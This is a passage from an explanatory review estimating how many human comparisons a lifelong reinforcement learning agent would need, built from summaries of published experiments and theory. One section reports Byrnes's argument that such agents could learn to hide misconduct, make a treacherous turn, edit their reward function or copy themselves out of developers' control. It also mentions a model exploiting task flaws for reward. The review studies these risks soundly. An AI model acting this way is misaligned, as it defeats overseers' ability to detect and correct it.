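Eight people gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks, and chose how many classes to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12, which allows between 2 and 3.6 bits per rating. The actual information per rating is lower, because some participants put only one clip in some classes. Agents trained on these ratings did nearly as well as agents trained on simulated ones, and participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants gave no comparisons, so the evidence that this method beats PEBBLE, SURF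 and QPA comes from simulated feedback. With equal numbers of labels, the method reached a significantly higher final score on four of six locomotion tasks, and a rater would have had half as many clips to watch.

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* asks people to score a whole episode from 0 to 10. To keep them consistent, the screen shows four episodes they have already scored, and they can revise those scores. People used about 300 scores to train a robot arm to press a button. Those scores cover as much behaviour as 900 of PEBBLE's comparisons.

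Software can compare each scored episode with every other one, so 300 scores yield up to 44,850 pairs, but one careless score can affect 299 of them. The researchers simulated this by adding random noise to scripted scores. At the lower noise level, roughly 10 percent of pairs ended up in the wrong order, and performance fell only slightly, partly because close scores were treated as weaker evidence of which episode was better. Scores of 5 and 6 put 94 percent of the weight on the higher-scored episode, while scores of 2 and 10 put 99.5 percent on it. Entropy sampling performed badly under the noise. Other query selection methods may have the same problem, because the pairs that a reward model predicts least confidently are often the ones that people get wrong.

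*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets users compare groups of clips. It arranges the agent's behaviours in a tree, with similar ones on the same branch. The user picks two groups and decides which is closer to the goal. Expert users recorded 86.7 percent more preferences this way than by comparing pairs of clips for the same amount of time. But preferences from a single group judgment overlap, so the gain in information is probably smaller. The paper also reports 69 percent higher final scores for the agents, but that figure comes from simulated users.

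## Why would a learner that never stops keep needing feedback?

In all the experiments so far, the reward model stopped changing once the teacher had answered the last question, and the agent's training eventually ended too. A lifelong learner would keep encountering situations that no rater had judged. It would also take on new tasks, and people might change their minds about the old ones.

### How a better agent outgrows its reward model

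A reward model is most accurate on behaviour that resembles the clips its raters have compared. As the policy improves, the agent does less and less of that behaviour, a change researchers call distribution shift. When a robot first gets to its feet, its raters may have compared only different ways of crawling, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

The resulting errors don't cancel out, because the agent looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can get a high prediction by being good or by being overrated. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 familiar plans and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the true values in each group follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors also follow bell curves, but are four times as large for the unfamiliar plans.

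| | Familiar plans | Unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Highest predicted value, on average | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| True value of that plan, on average | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The agent will usually pick the unfamiliar plan, even though the best-looking familiar one is actually worth twice as much. Searching more plans makes the overestimate larger. It would grow from 5.8 points to 8.7 with a million plans in each group.

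If raters judge an overrated plan that the agent has chosen, the plan's predicted value falls and the agent moves on to the next overrated one. In an Atari game, the agent should run out of overrated plans fairly soon, because there are only so many things to do. In an open-ended world, new plans keep appearing, so raters have to keep correcting the agent's predictions.

### Feedback only at the start

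To test what happens when the corrections stop, Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the beginning of training and let the agent continue with the resulting reward model. The scripted teacher gave 700 answers on each robot task and 5,000 on each Atari game, about as many as in the normal version.

The agents did poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that pursuing this part can lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same events over and over.

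This makes sense because a beginner at Pong constantly misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent. From comparisons of its early clips, the agent would learn a lot about losing points and little about winning them. If only missing the ball lowers the reward, an endless volley is perfect play. By the time the agent was good enough to win points, the questions had stopped. The teacher made no mistakes and gave nearly the usual number of answers, so the timing of the questions must have caused most of the failure.

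When Christiano and colleagues collected feedback throughout training, they trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers. They wanted new answers, which can reflect a distribution shift, to keep enough weight as the total grew. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, the oldest 2,500 had dropped out. A batch of 100 new answers then made up 3.3 percent of the training data, compared with 1.8 percent if they had kept every answer.

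Dropping old answers is fairly safe in Pong, because another clip will soon show a missed ball. Over a longer life, doing so could remove lessons about rare events. A household robot might learn in its first month not to pour water near a socket, then go years without producing another clip of that mistake.

### Learning a new task from a few hundred answers

A long life would be very expensive if every new task cost as much as the first. But related tasks have a lot in common. Judging whether a robot arm has opened a door, for example, has much in common with judging whether it has opened a drawer. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, therefore pretrain the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks:

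$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

$\psi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $D_i$ for the comparisons from old task $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the usual loss. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The inner expression, $\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i)$, gives the weights after one small training step on task $i$. The update moves the starting weights to a point from which one such step works well for every old task. After each session of questions on a new task, the reward model returns to these starting weights and refits to all the answers for that task.

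Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others. They also tried two simpler tasks, in which an agent has to reach a point.

| New task | Scripted comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 200 | 64 |
| Closing a door | 200 | 100 |
| Unlocking a door | 500 | – |
| Pressing a button | 500 | – |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | – |
| Sweeping an object into a target | 2,500 | – |
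| Moving a two-jointed arm to a point | – | 48 |
| Moving a small mass to a point | – | 36 |

With the scripted comparisons, the method succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks, using feedback budgets about a twentieth of PEBBLE's. Hejna and Sadigh also tested PEBBLE with clips as long as their own and 20 times as many answers, and it did no better than their method. Halving the new method's budget made little difference on three of the six tasks.

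The new tasks involved different objects, but the robot arm and its controls stayed the same. In a separate test, the Cheetah robot was pretrained on ten speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second, then needed only about 100 comparisons to learn to run at 1.5. PEBBLE performed far worse with 1,000. But the new speed was in the middle of the old ones, so the reward model mostly had to interpolate.

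Pretraining also took 1.5 million comparisons, because Hejna and Sadigh used 25 variants of each of the ten old tasks and 6,000 comparisons per variant. These took no rater time because the old tasks already had reward functions. People would have needed 1,250 to 2,083 hours to answer them at three to five seconds each. Over the six test tasks, the method saved an average of about 15,500 comparisons per task relative to PEBBLE, so if people had answered the pretraining comparisons, it would have taken about 97 new tasks to save as many as pretraining used. A lifelong learner might well face that many tasks. Fewer pretraining comparisons might also have been enough, but Hejna and Sadigh did not test how few.

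There is much less evidence from people. One expert gave all the human answers in the table, and three more users tried the two-jointed arm. Many of the pairs that disagreement sampling picked looked like identical clips. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip such pairs, and on the Meta-World tasks they chose half the questions at random. Pretraining also helped with this problem, because the arm moved toward the objects sooner and produced clips that were easier to tell apart.

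Earlier tasks can also mislead the reward model. A robot arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way, but the pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh think pretraining constrained the reward model too much here. They expect starting from scratch to work better when a new task is very unlike the old ones.

### Ten questions for a familiar kind of goal

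*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used only ten comparisons per new task, but its new tasks were much closer to the old ones. Its method, ANOLE, first trains one policy on many versions of a task. The policy receives a short list of numbers, $z$, that represents the goal. A second network predicts which of two attempts a teacher with goal $z$ would prefer. For a new goal, ANOLE draws a pool of candidate values of $z$, collects the teacher's comparisons, and keeps the candidate for which the network's predictions match the most comparisons.

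If the teacher never erred, each well-chosen question could eliminate half the candidates. Since real teachers do err, Ren and colleagues treat the problem as a guessing game in which the other player may sometimes lie. They give every candidate a weight:

$$w = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-m} \binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

$K$ is the total number of questions, $k$ the number asked so far, $E$ the number of wrong answers allowed, and $m$ the number of answers that contradict the candidate. The weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could still turn out if the candidate were the true goal. With ten questions and two errors allowed, every candidate starts with a weight of $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$. After the first answer, a candidate that matches it has a weight of 46, and one that contradicts it has a weight of 10. ANOLE searches for the question that leaves the smallest total weight in the worse of its two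 outcomes.

By the same arithmetic, ten questions can separate at most 18 goals with certainty, because there are 1,024 possible patterns of ten two-way answers and each candidate goal needs 56 of them. That was enough here because the goals differed only in direction, speed or location. In two of the three tasks that Ren and colleagues tested with human answers, the robot only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards.

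In the main experiments, the scripted teacher gave a wrong answer 20 percent of the time. At that rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong in about a third of runs. ANOLE performed much better than a search that discarded candidates after one mismatch, though still worse than it did with a perfect teacher. Human teachers were wrong only 6.2 percent of the time, and the agents did better with them than with the error-prone scripted teacher. However, the people saw simple two-dimensional drawings of the robot's path and the goal, which made the questions unusually easy.

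ANOLE cannot handle a change in how the world responds to the agent's actions, such as a floor becoming slippery. The method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) also adapts to new tasks from a few comparisons, but represents the tasks differently.

The amount of feedback a new task needs in these studies seems to depend mainly on how unfamiliar the task is. A new direction took ten comparisons, a new running speed about 100, and a new object between 200 and 2,500. The methods differ, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The total feedback a lifelong learner needed would depend heavily on how often it met something unlike anything it had done before.

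### Training on after the raters leave

Agents can also keep improving for a while without raters. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who had watched agents learn bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person rated the agent continuously on a scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten in the other games. A reward model then replaced the raters while the agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling, or 50 in the other games.

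The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of play at different times. Ji and Chen suspect that people first reward an agent for trying things out and later expect results. They therefore turned the ratings into comparisons only between moments in the same five-second window, and counted small differences as ties. At two ratings per second, ten minutes of rating yields about 10,800 pairs, though these overlap heavily.

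Ji and Chen compared this method with a reward model trained to predict the ratings directly. With data from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, agents trained on comparisons did better in all three games after the raters left. With data from all 50 people, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. A version in which 50 people's reward models voted on each pair worked best overall. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it beat a reward that experts wrote by hand, but it used more than eight hours of rating for each of those games rather than ten minutes.

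These agents may have done better without raters than the Pong agent because their raters had watched them learn, so the ratings covered some competent play. The agents had also received the game's own occasional rewards while people were rating. Feedback could evidently pause for up to five times as long as it had lasted, but 50 minutes in a small game is little evidence about a pause of several years.

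Another reason a long-lived agent needs fresh feedback is that people's standards drift. Comparing only moments a few seconds apart makes the data more consistent, but if people really do want something different from a skilled agent than from a beginner, someone still has to tell the agent.

### Keeping the old answers

New feedback can also damage what a model learned from old feedback, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *COPR* (2024) measures it in a language model that learns three tasks in sequence from people's rankings of answers. The tasks are answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts and writing positive endings to film reviews. A model that imitated the best answers scored 0.825 on question answering when it trained on all three tasks together, but 0.772 when it learned them one after another.

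The COPR method keeps 5 percent of the old data and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from what it learned from that data. After all three tasks, the model scored 0.860 on the questions, close to the 0.867 of a model retrained on all the data. Without the penalty, the average over the three tasks fell from 0.774 to 0.700. Keeping 1 percent of the old data instead of 5 lowered the average only to 0.764.

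Preventing forgetting therefore takes storage and computation but little rater time, as long as someone keeps the old answers. The household robot's lesson about water and sockets could stay in a small archive even after it dropped out of the latest 3,000 answers.

Three tasks is a short sequence, however, and none of them requires the model to reverse something it learned earlier. Suppose a family used to want a robot to wake them at seven and now wants to sleep until nine. If the robot keeps training on the old answers, it will preserve a preference the family no longer has. Someone would have to notice which answers were out of date and replace them.

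### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that even plentiful human judgments would not be enough for brain-like AI. A language model gets most of its abilities from imitating human text. Human feedback then makes some of its behaviour more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much. Byrnes calls this "a gentle thumb on the scale". A brain-like AI would not learn by imitation in this way, so reinforcement learning would have to build its behaviour from scratch, which requires much stronger optimisation.

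Strong optimisation exploits a reward model's errors, as in the example with 2,000 plans. When this happens to a language model, it tends to print harmless nonsense, such as one word repeated. Byrnes expects a worse result from brain-like AI, because the planning ability that would let it succeed at unfamiliar projects would work just as well for a goal nobody intended.

Byrnes also argues that people can only mark down misconduct they notice, so their feedback fits "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things" equally well. Byrnes predicts that the agent would learn not to get caught. It would behave well while people could still stop it and turn against them once they couldn't. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn.

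More comparisons of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a vase and hides the pieces before the clip starts. If the clip looks the same as one in which nothing broke, the rater's answer gives no information about the vase. The feedback can even make things worse. A rater will prefer a tidy room to one full of broken china, which rewards the robot for hiding the pieces.

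Byrnes doubts that spot checks can work for an agent that keeps learning. After six months of building a company, an agent would base each decision on everything it had learned. Someone who saw only one decision could not tell whether it was good without redoing much of the work. Byrnes makes this point about using a weaker AI to check 0.1 percent of a stronger one's decisions, but it applies at least as well to a person who watches a two-second clip.

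### Can continued feedback answer it?

The best reply is that people can keep giving feedback for as long as the agent learns. The Pong experiment supports this, since the trouble came from collecting all the feedback at the start. Byrnes accepts part of the reply. In the agents he has in mind, the critic estimates the value of a new plan before the agent tries it, and the estimate may be wrong. Once the agent has carried out the plan, the reward corrects the critic for next time.

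Byrnes names two exceptions. Some acts are irreversible, such as editing the reward function or sending a copy of the agent out of its developers' control, so a correction afterwards comes too late. An agent may also deliberately avoid an experience that would change it, as people avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted.

When the reward comes from a learned model, the correction that follows a new act is only a prediction, and it may be wrong until a rater has judged something similar. How quickly the error disappears therefore depends on how often raters look. In the 2017 Atari runs, they saw 0.55 percent of the agent's experience. If that sample were random, they would have a 0.55 percent chance of seeing a mistake that happened once, a 42 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that happened 100 times, and a 94 percent chance if it happened 500 times.

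Continued feedback should work reasonably well for mistakes that are frequent, visible and reversible. Showing raters clips on which several reward models disagree could help them catch rarer mistakes. The agent would have to ask before doing anything irreversible, and the rater would have to trust its account of what the plan would do.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects techniques such as learning from human feedback to carry over to brain-like systems. He also expects weaker versions of these systems to come first. People could measure how well feedback works on those versions, but tests on an agent too weak to deceive its raters cannot show what a stronger one would do.

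Another commenter argues that judging is often easier than doing, and that a reward model could be as capable as the agent it judges. Learned classifiers such as spam filters already hold up well against people who try to fool them. Byrnes answers that developers improve spam filters by watching them fail, which doesn't work if the first failure is a treacherous turn. A reward model clever enough to see through a scheming agent would itself have to be a trustworthy AI of a kind nobody knows how to build.

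A third commenter points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 exploited flaws in its tasks to earn reward, and that Claude 4 did this much less after the company worked on the problem. Byrnes agrees that developers can fix misbehaviour they can see, but worries about an agent that hides it.

Nobody has built a brain-like AI, so the prediction of a treacherous turn is untested. The claim that raters cannot correct behavior they never detect is much more secure, because it follows directly from the fact that the reward model gets its data from raters. It is less clear that an agent would learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well, since the raters' answers are consistent with both.

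Byrnes would rather write the reward function as readable code and base it on the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes guesses that the human genome specifies compassion and respect for norms in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. One of the main aims of Byrnes's research is to find out what those lines are.

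## How many comparisons would a lifetime of learning take?

Nobody has measured how many comparisons a lifetime of learning would take. The 2017 Atari runs lasted 926 hours of game time, and Ji and Chen left agents to train without raters for at most 50 minutes. Any figure for a lifetime has to be extrapolated, and it depends far more on the method of extrapolation than on the data.

Suppose an agent runs for 16 hours a day for 20 years, or $20 \times 365 \times 16 = 116{,}800$ hours. At 15 steps per second, the speed of the Atari agents, it would take 6.3 billion steps, 126 times as many as in an Atari run.

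### A constant rate

Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for 926 hours of play, or 5.94 an hour. At that rate, 116,800 hours would take about 694,000 comparisons.

But the hourly rate depends heavily on when the researchers stopped training. The backflip took 900 comparisons over about 70 hours of simulated experience, or nearly 13 an hour, which gives 1.5 million over a lifetime. The Enduro agent that kept level with traffic used about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames. If each frame is one step, that is 74 hours, and the lifetime total is 2 million. Both behaviours took far fewer comparisons than a normal Atari game, and their lifetime totals are larger only because their training was so short.

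A constant rate would make sense if the agent met unfamiliar situations as often in its twentieth year as in its first. That is hardly true of a single Atari game, and the assumption is probably too pessimistic for most lives.

### A falling rate

The Atari raters did not in fact work at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of random play before training began and then asked fewer and fewer questions per hour. After $T$ steps, the rate was roughly proportional to

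$$\frac{T_0}{T + T_0}$$

with $T_0$ equal to 5 million. The rate had therefore halved after 5 million steps and fallen to an eleventh by the end of the run. The researchers wanted a good reward model early on, but also some later answers for the new situations that a better agent reaches.

Adding up this rate over time gives the total number of comparisons:

$$N(T) = 500 + k \ln\Big(1 + \frac{T}{T_0}\Big)$$

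The original run determines the constant $k$. It lasted 50 million steps, so $T/T_0$ was 10, and it used 5,000 comparisons after the initial 500. That makes $k = 5{,}000 / \ln 11 \approx 2{,}085$. For the 20-year agent, $T/T_0$ is about 1,261 and $\ln(1 + T/T_0)$ is about 7.14, so the total is $500 + 2{,}085 \times 7.14$, or about 15,400 comparisons.

| | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
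| First year | 34,700 | 9,200 |
| Twentieth year | 34,700 | 107 |
| All 20 years | 694,000 | 15,400 |

The units are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the length of the run in timesteps but the schedule in frames, and an Atari agent normally acts only once every four frames. If $T_0$ means 5 million raw frames, $T/T_0$ was 40 in the original run and the lifetime total drops to about 12,000. But the same appendix describes 25 timesteps as 1.7 seconds at 15 frames per second, which treats a frame as a step, so 15,400 is more likely. The paper also says that the rate fell in stages, once every 5 million frames, which gives a total of about 13,700. These differences are small compared with the 45-fold gap between the two columns.

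The formula is much more doubtful. It was a design choice for a single game whose rules and goal never changed. Christiano and colleagues did not test it against a constant rate, and Lee and colleagues later found that asking more questions early or late made little difference on most robot tasks. The formula was good enough for 50 million steps of Pong, but that does not show that two questions a week would be enough for an agent in its twentieth year. Those questions would cover about six minutes of footage from that year's 5,840 hours of activity. The formula also would not add questions when the agent's circumstances changed, such as after a move to another country.

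The falling rate would also undermine another part of the 2017 design, which trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers. Those answers would span about a month of the agent's life at a constant 5.94 an hour, but more than 15 years under the falling schedule. The reward model would then still be learning from judgments of how the agent behaved at age five.

The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of experience if the rate at which the agent needs new answers halves every time its total experience doubles. Intermediate assumptions are just as easy to defend. If the number grew with the square root of experience, the total would be $5{,}500 \times \sqrt{126}$, or about 62,000.

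### Counting tasks instead of hours

Multiplying the number of distinct tasks by the number of comparisons per task may give a better estimate than one based on hours. An agent that spends a decade washing dishes needs little new feedback, while one that learns a new trade every month needs a lot.

Measured requirements range from 50 comparisons, for the later backflips, to 5,500, for an Atari game. Some robot-arm tasks took far more, but most of those used scripted teachers and very short clips. Hejna and Sadigh found that transfer between tasks cut the comparisons needed to about a twentieth of the usual number, and the table applies that reduction to the Atari figure. The number of tasks in a lifetime is a guess. Over 20 years, 100 tasks would mean a new one about every ten weeks, 1,000 would mean about one a week, and 10,000 would mean more than one a day.

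| Distinct tasks | 50 comparisons each | 275 each (5,500 with transfer) | 5,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 27,500 | 550,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 275,000 | 5.5 million |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 2.75 million | 55 million |

The 50-comparison column is optimistic, because nobody scored those backflips. The transfer column leaves out the 1.5 million scripted comparisons that Hejna and Sadigh used for pretraining.

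The table also relies on tasks having clear boundaries, but loading a dishwasher could count as one task, as part of tidying a kitchen, or as a hundred tasks for a hundred kinds of crockery. If tasks are divided more finely, each should resemble the last more closely and so need fewer comparisons. The middle of the table, a few hundred thousand comparisons, is close to the constant-rate estimate, but this is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, not independent confirmation.

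### When one agent has many things to learn

Multiplying the number of tasks by a fixed number of comparisons per task works only if each comparison is about the task it is meant to teach. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) shows how this condition can fail when one agent learns many behaviours at once, such as running, jumping and kicking a ball.

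Suppose there are $N$ wanted behaviours, all equally common, and a share $p$ of the agent's clips shows none of them. Software picks one behaviour, say kicking, and then draws two clips at random for a rater to compare. The comparison is informative about kicking only if the first clip shows it and the second shows something else. The chance of this is

$$\frac{1-p}{N}\Big(1 - \frac{1-p}{N}\Big)$$

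which falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$. The number of behaviours that need feedback grows at the same time, so the total grows with the square of $N$. The table works this out for $p$ = 50 percent and 50 informative comparisons per behaviour.

| Wanted behaviours | Chance that a question is informative | Questions needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 530 |
| 16 | 3% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1 million |
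| 1,000 | 0.05% | 100 million |

Hussonnois and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated circular room divided into sectors, with between 2 and 16 for the agent to learn to visit. A program supplied the feedback. With comparisons, the agent covered the sectors noticeably less well once there were four, and coverage worsened as the number grew. In their own method, the rater watches one clip and either names the behaviour or marks it as irrelevant. With this feedback, the agent covered all the sectors fairly evenly. The chance that a label is informative is $1-p$, however many behaviours there are.

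The 100 million in the last row is unrealistic because it assumes that software picks clips at random. Once a network can roughly recognise kicking, software can select clips that probably show it, and the total again grows in proportion to $N$. Hussonnois and colleagues select clips this way. When they drew clips at random, only 15 percent of the labels for a four-legged robot and 2 percent for a one-legged robot went to wanted behaviours. With selected clips, the share was above 50 percent for every robot they tested.

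Naming behaviours is also quick. The researchers taught an agent four sectors in about 20 minutes with 400 of their own labels, although these disagreed with the program's labels 30 percent of the time. But a name gives the agent less information than a judgment. The agent cannot learn from the label "running" whether it ran well, or whether it should have been running at all while carrying a tray of glasses. A lifelong learner would probably need names to sort its experience into kinds of behaviour, and comparisons to rank examples within each kind. The rater would also have to keep adding names, whereas these experiments used a fixed list of wanted behaviours.

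### Bounds that do not grow with time

All the extrapolations above start from what researchers happened to do. Theorists have instead asked how many questions an ideal method would need, and under some conditions the answer does not depend on how long the agent lives.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, analyse an agent that first explores without any reward and then asks a teacher whether particular actions in its memory were good or bad. It chooses all its questions before the teacher answers any of them. Each new question is about the action on which two possible reward functions can differ most while still roughly agreeing on the actions already chosen. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

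$$\frac{H \cdot \dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode. $\dim$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and is about $d$ if the reward depends on a weighted sum of $d$ known features. $\Delta$ measures the teacher's reliability. A teacher who always has at least an 80 percent chance of being right has a $\Delta$ of 0.3. With a 60 percent chance, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and the learner may need to ask nine times as many questions.

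The bound doesn't depend on how complex the environment is or how accurate the agent has to be. This is because the reward has only two values. If the teacher is right more often than not about every action, a limited number of answers is enough to identify the good actions, and no error remains after that. In a small simulation by Kong and Yang, an agent needed about 70 well-chosen questions to get within 0.02 of the best possible score, compared with about 200 questions chosen at random.

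To get this result, they assume that:

- the environment and the reward never change;
- the true pattern of the teacher's answers is among the functions the agent considers;
- the teacher beats chance by a fixed margin on every single action;
- exploration has already covered everything that matters.

An agent in the open world would satisfy none of these. The factor $H$ is also a problem, because it comes from learning a separate reward function for each step of an episode, and a lifelong learner has no episodes. If its whole life counted as one episode, the bound would grow in proportion to its age. Using the same reward function at every step could avoid this. For several tasks, Kong and Yang reuse the exploration but repeat the questioning for each one, so the total number of questions still grows with the number of tasks.

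Their teacher labels single actions instead of comparing clips, but this difference probably matters less. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves that in bandit problems, where each choice has an immediate payoff and no later consequences, comparisons are as statistically efficient as seeing the reward directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) also bound the number of comparisons in such problems. Their agent asks about a pair of actions only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold, and each answer reduces its uncertainty about similar pairs. With $d$ features, the agent can be uncertain in only a limited number of different directions, so it asks at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ questions.

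Here $\Delta$ instead means the smallest gap in reward between the best action and any worse one, in any situation the agent might face. A world with enough variety will contain some near-ties, such as two almost equally sensible ways to stack plates, and a single one can make the bound enormous. If the smallest gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound rises a hundredfold. In practice, an agent could ignore gaps that nobody cares about and lose a little reward each time. Ji and colleagues also adapted the method to a language model, where it used about half as many human preferences and did slightly better on a set of standard tests. That reduction is useful, but it is far from reaching a point where the model needs no more feedback.

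*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) is closer to the 2017 schedule. Its bound on the number of questions grows with the logarithm of time when rewards are simple and the best action is clearly better than the others. This gives the falling rate some theoretical support, but only for problems where nothing really new appears late.

#### How much error is acceptable?

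The clearest account of when feedback has to keep pace with time comes from a problem without rewards. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Active Online Learning with Hidden Shifting Domains*, study a program that makes a prediction at every step of a long stream, such as a rating of the mood of each new tweet, and can pay to see some of the correct answers. With $d$ features, $T$ steps and $B$ paid answers, its total excess error is about

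$$\frac{dT}{B}$$

and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. If people care about the average error per step, $T$ cancels out. With 100 features and an average error of 0.01, about 10,000 answers are enough for any length of life. If they want the total error to stay below a fixed limit, $B$ has to grow in proportion to $T$. Keeping the total below 1,000 over 6.3 billion steps would take about 630 million answers. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the contrast between them means much.

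A fixed average rate of mistakes is acceptable for minor ones like dropping cutlery, but people care about the total number of house fires. The same agent might therefore need a modest number of human comparisons for ordinary competence and a number that keeps growing for safety, unless something other than comparisons prevents the rare disasters.

The worst case overstates how much feedback a life with long routine stretches would need. Suppose a program spends 100 of its million steps in a setting that varies in 100 ways, and the rest in a setting that varies in only one. Chen and colleagues show that asking in proportion to uncertainty then takes about 80 times fewer answers than the general formula suggests, even if nobody tells the program which setting it is in. Their result supports concentrating feedback on new situations instead of spreading it evenly over time, but it still requires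 one correct function that covers every setting and never changes.

#### Corrections shared across tasks

A lifetime of tasks would also take less feedback if people wanted some of the same things in all of them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a known part for each task, such as parking the car, and an unknown part that applies to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. In each task, the agent proposes what to do, and a person demonstrates the right behaviour if the proposal is bad enough.

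The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible values for the unknown part and acts on its centre. Each correction rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the agent encloses what is left in a new one, whose volume is at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the old volume, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10 features, each correction is only guaranteed to shrink the volume by at least 4.4 percent, but the reductions multiply. The number of corrections is at most proportional to $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the loss people will tolerate, no matter how many tasks follow or who chooses them.

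Of these guarantees, this one comes closest to what a lifelong learner would need, because it allows new tasks to keep arriving forever. But a demonstration usually contains much more information than a comparison. And although the number of corrections is limited, the person has to check the agent's proposal in every task to know whether it needs correcting, so 10,000 tasks would require 10,000 checks.

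#### Where the guarantees fail

Some recent methods don't limit the number of questions. The method in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) handles much more flexible reward functions and covers actions with later consequences, but its agent asks for one comparison after every pair of episodes. The agent's behaviour approaches the best possible while the number of comparisons keeps growing. With hour-long episodes, the 20-year agent would need 58,400 comparisons, each requiring a rater to judge two hours of behaviour.

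A poor rule for choosing questions can also waste a lifetime of answers. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct a case with one good action and two equally bad ones. An existing method keeps trying both bad actions because it is uncertain how each compares with the good one. But it collects comparisons of the two bad actions with each other, which never resolve that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16 percent, the method stays well short of the best policy for $e^{r/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for changing the original policy. If $r$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, that is 243 million rounds. Li and Yan avoid this problem by comparing an action from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it.

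A more ordinary problem is that people change their minds. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that a user's preferences can drift at any time, so the agent has to revise old preferences as well as add new ones. Fixed limits on the number of questions then no longer hold, because part of what the agent has learned keeps going out of date. If one task's worth of preferences changed every month, the agent would have to relearn 240 tasks' worth in 20 years. That would take 12,000 comparisons at 50 per task, or 1.3 million at 5,500 per task, even if the agent never took on a new task.

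### Could a million comparisons do the work of a billion?

The most optimistic published figures come from language models. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, on choices between two answers to the same prompt. Their method handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
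2. Software picks one pair of answers per prompt by disagreement sampling, using an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model.
3. A rater chooses between those two answers.
4. The reward model and the language model both update before the next batch.

Training a language model continuously like this usually makes it better for a while and then suddenly much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

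They compared the method with an offline one, which collects all its choices between the original model's answers before training starts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method performed as well as the offline method did with 200,000, measured by how often a rater prefers the trained model's answers to the original model's.

A reward model answered all of these questions in place of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. Asghari and colleagues argue that its judgments are more complex than anything the small model can produce, so the results should carry over to people. That argument is reasonable but incomplete. The simulated rater never gets tired or changes its standards, and it also graded the final results, so an agent that learned its quirks would have scored well for doing so.

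The researchers then extended both curves and projected that a million choices with their method would match a billion offline. They assumed that the win rate after $n$ choices follows

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

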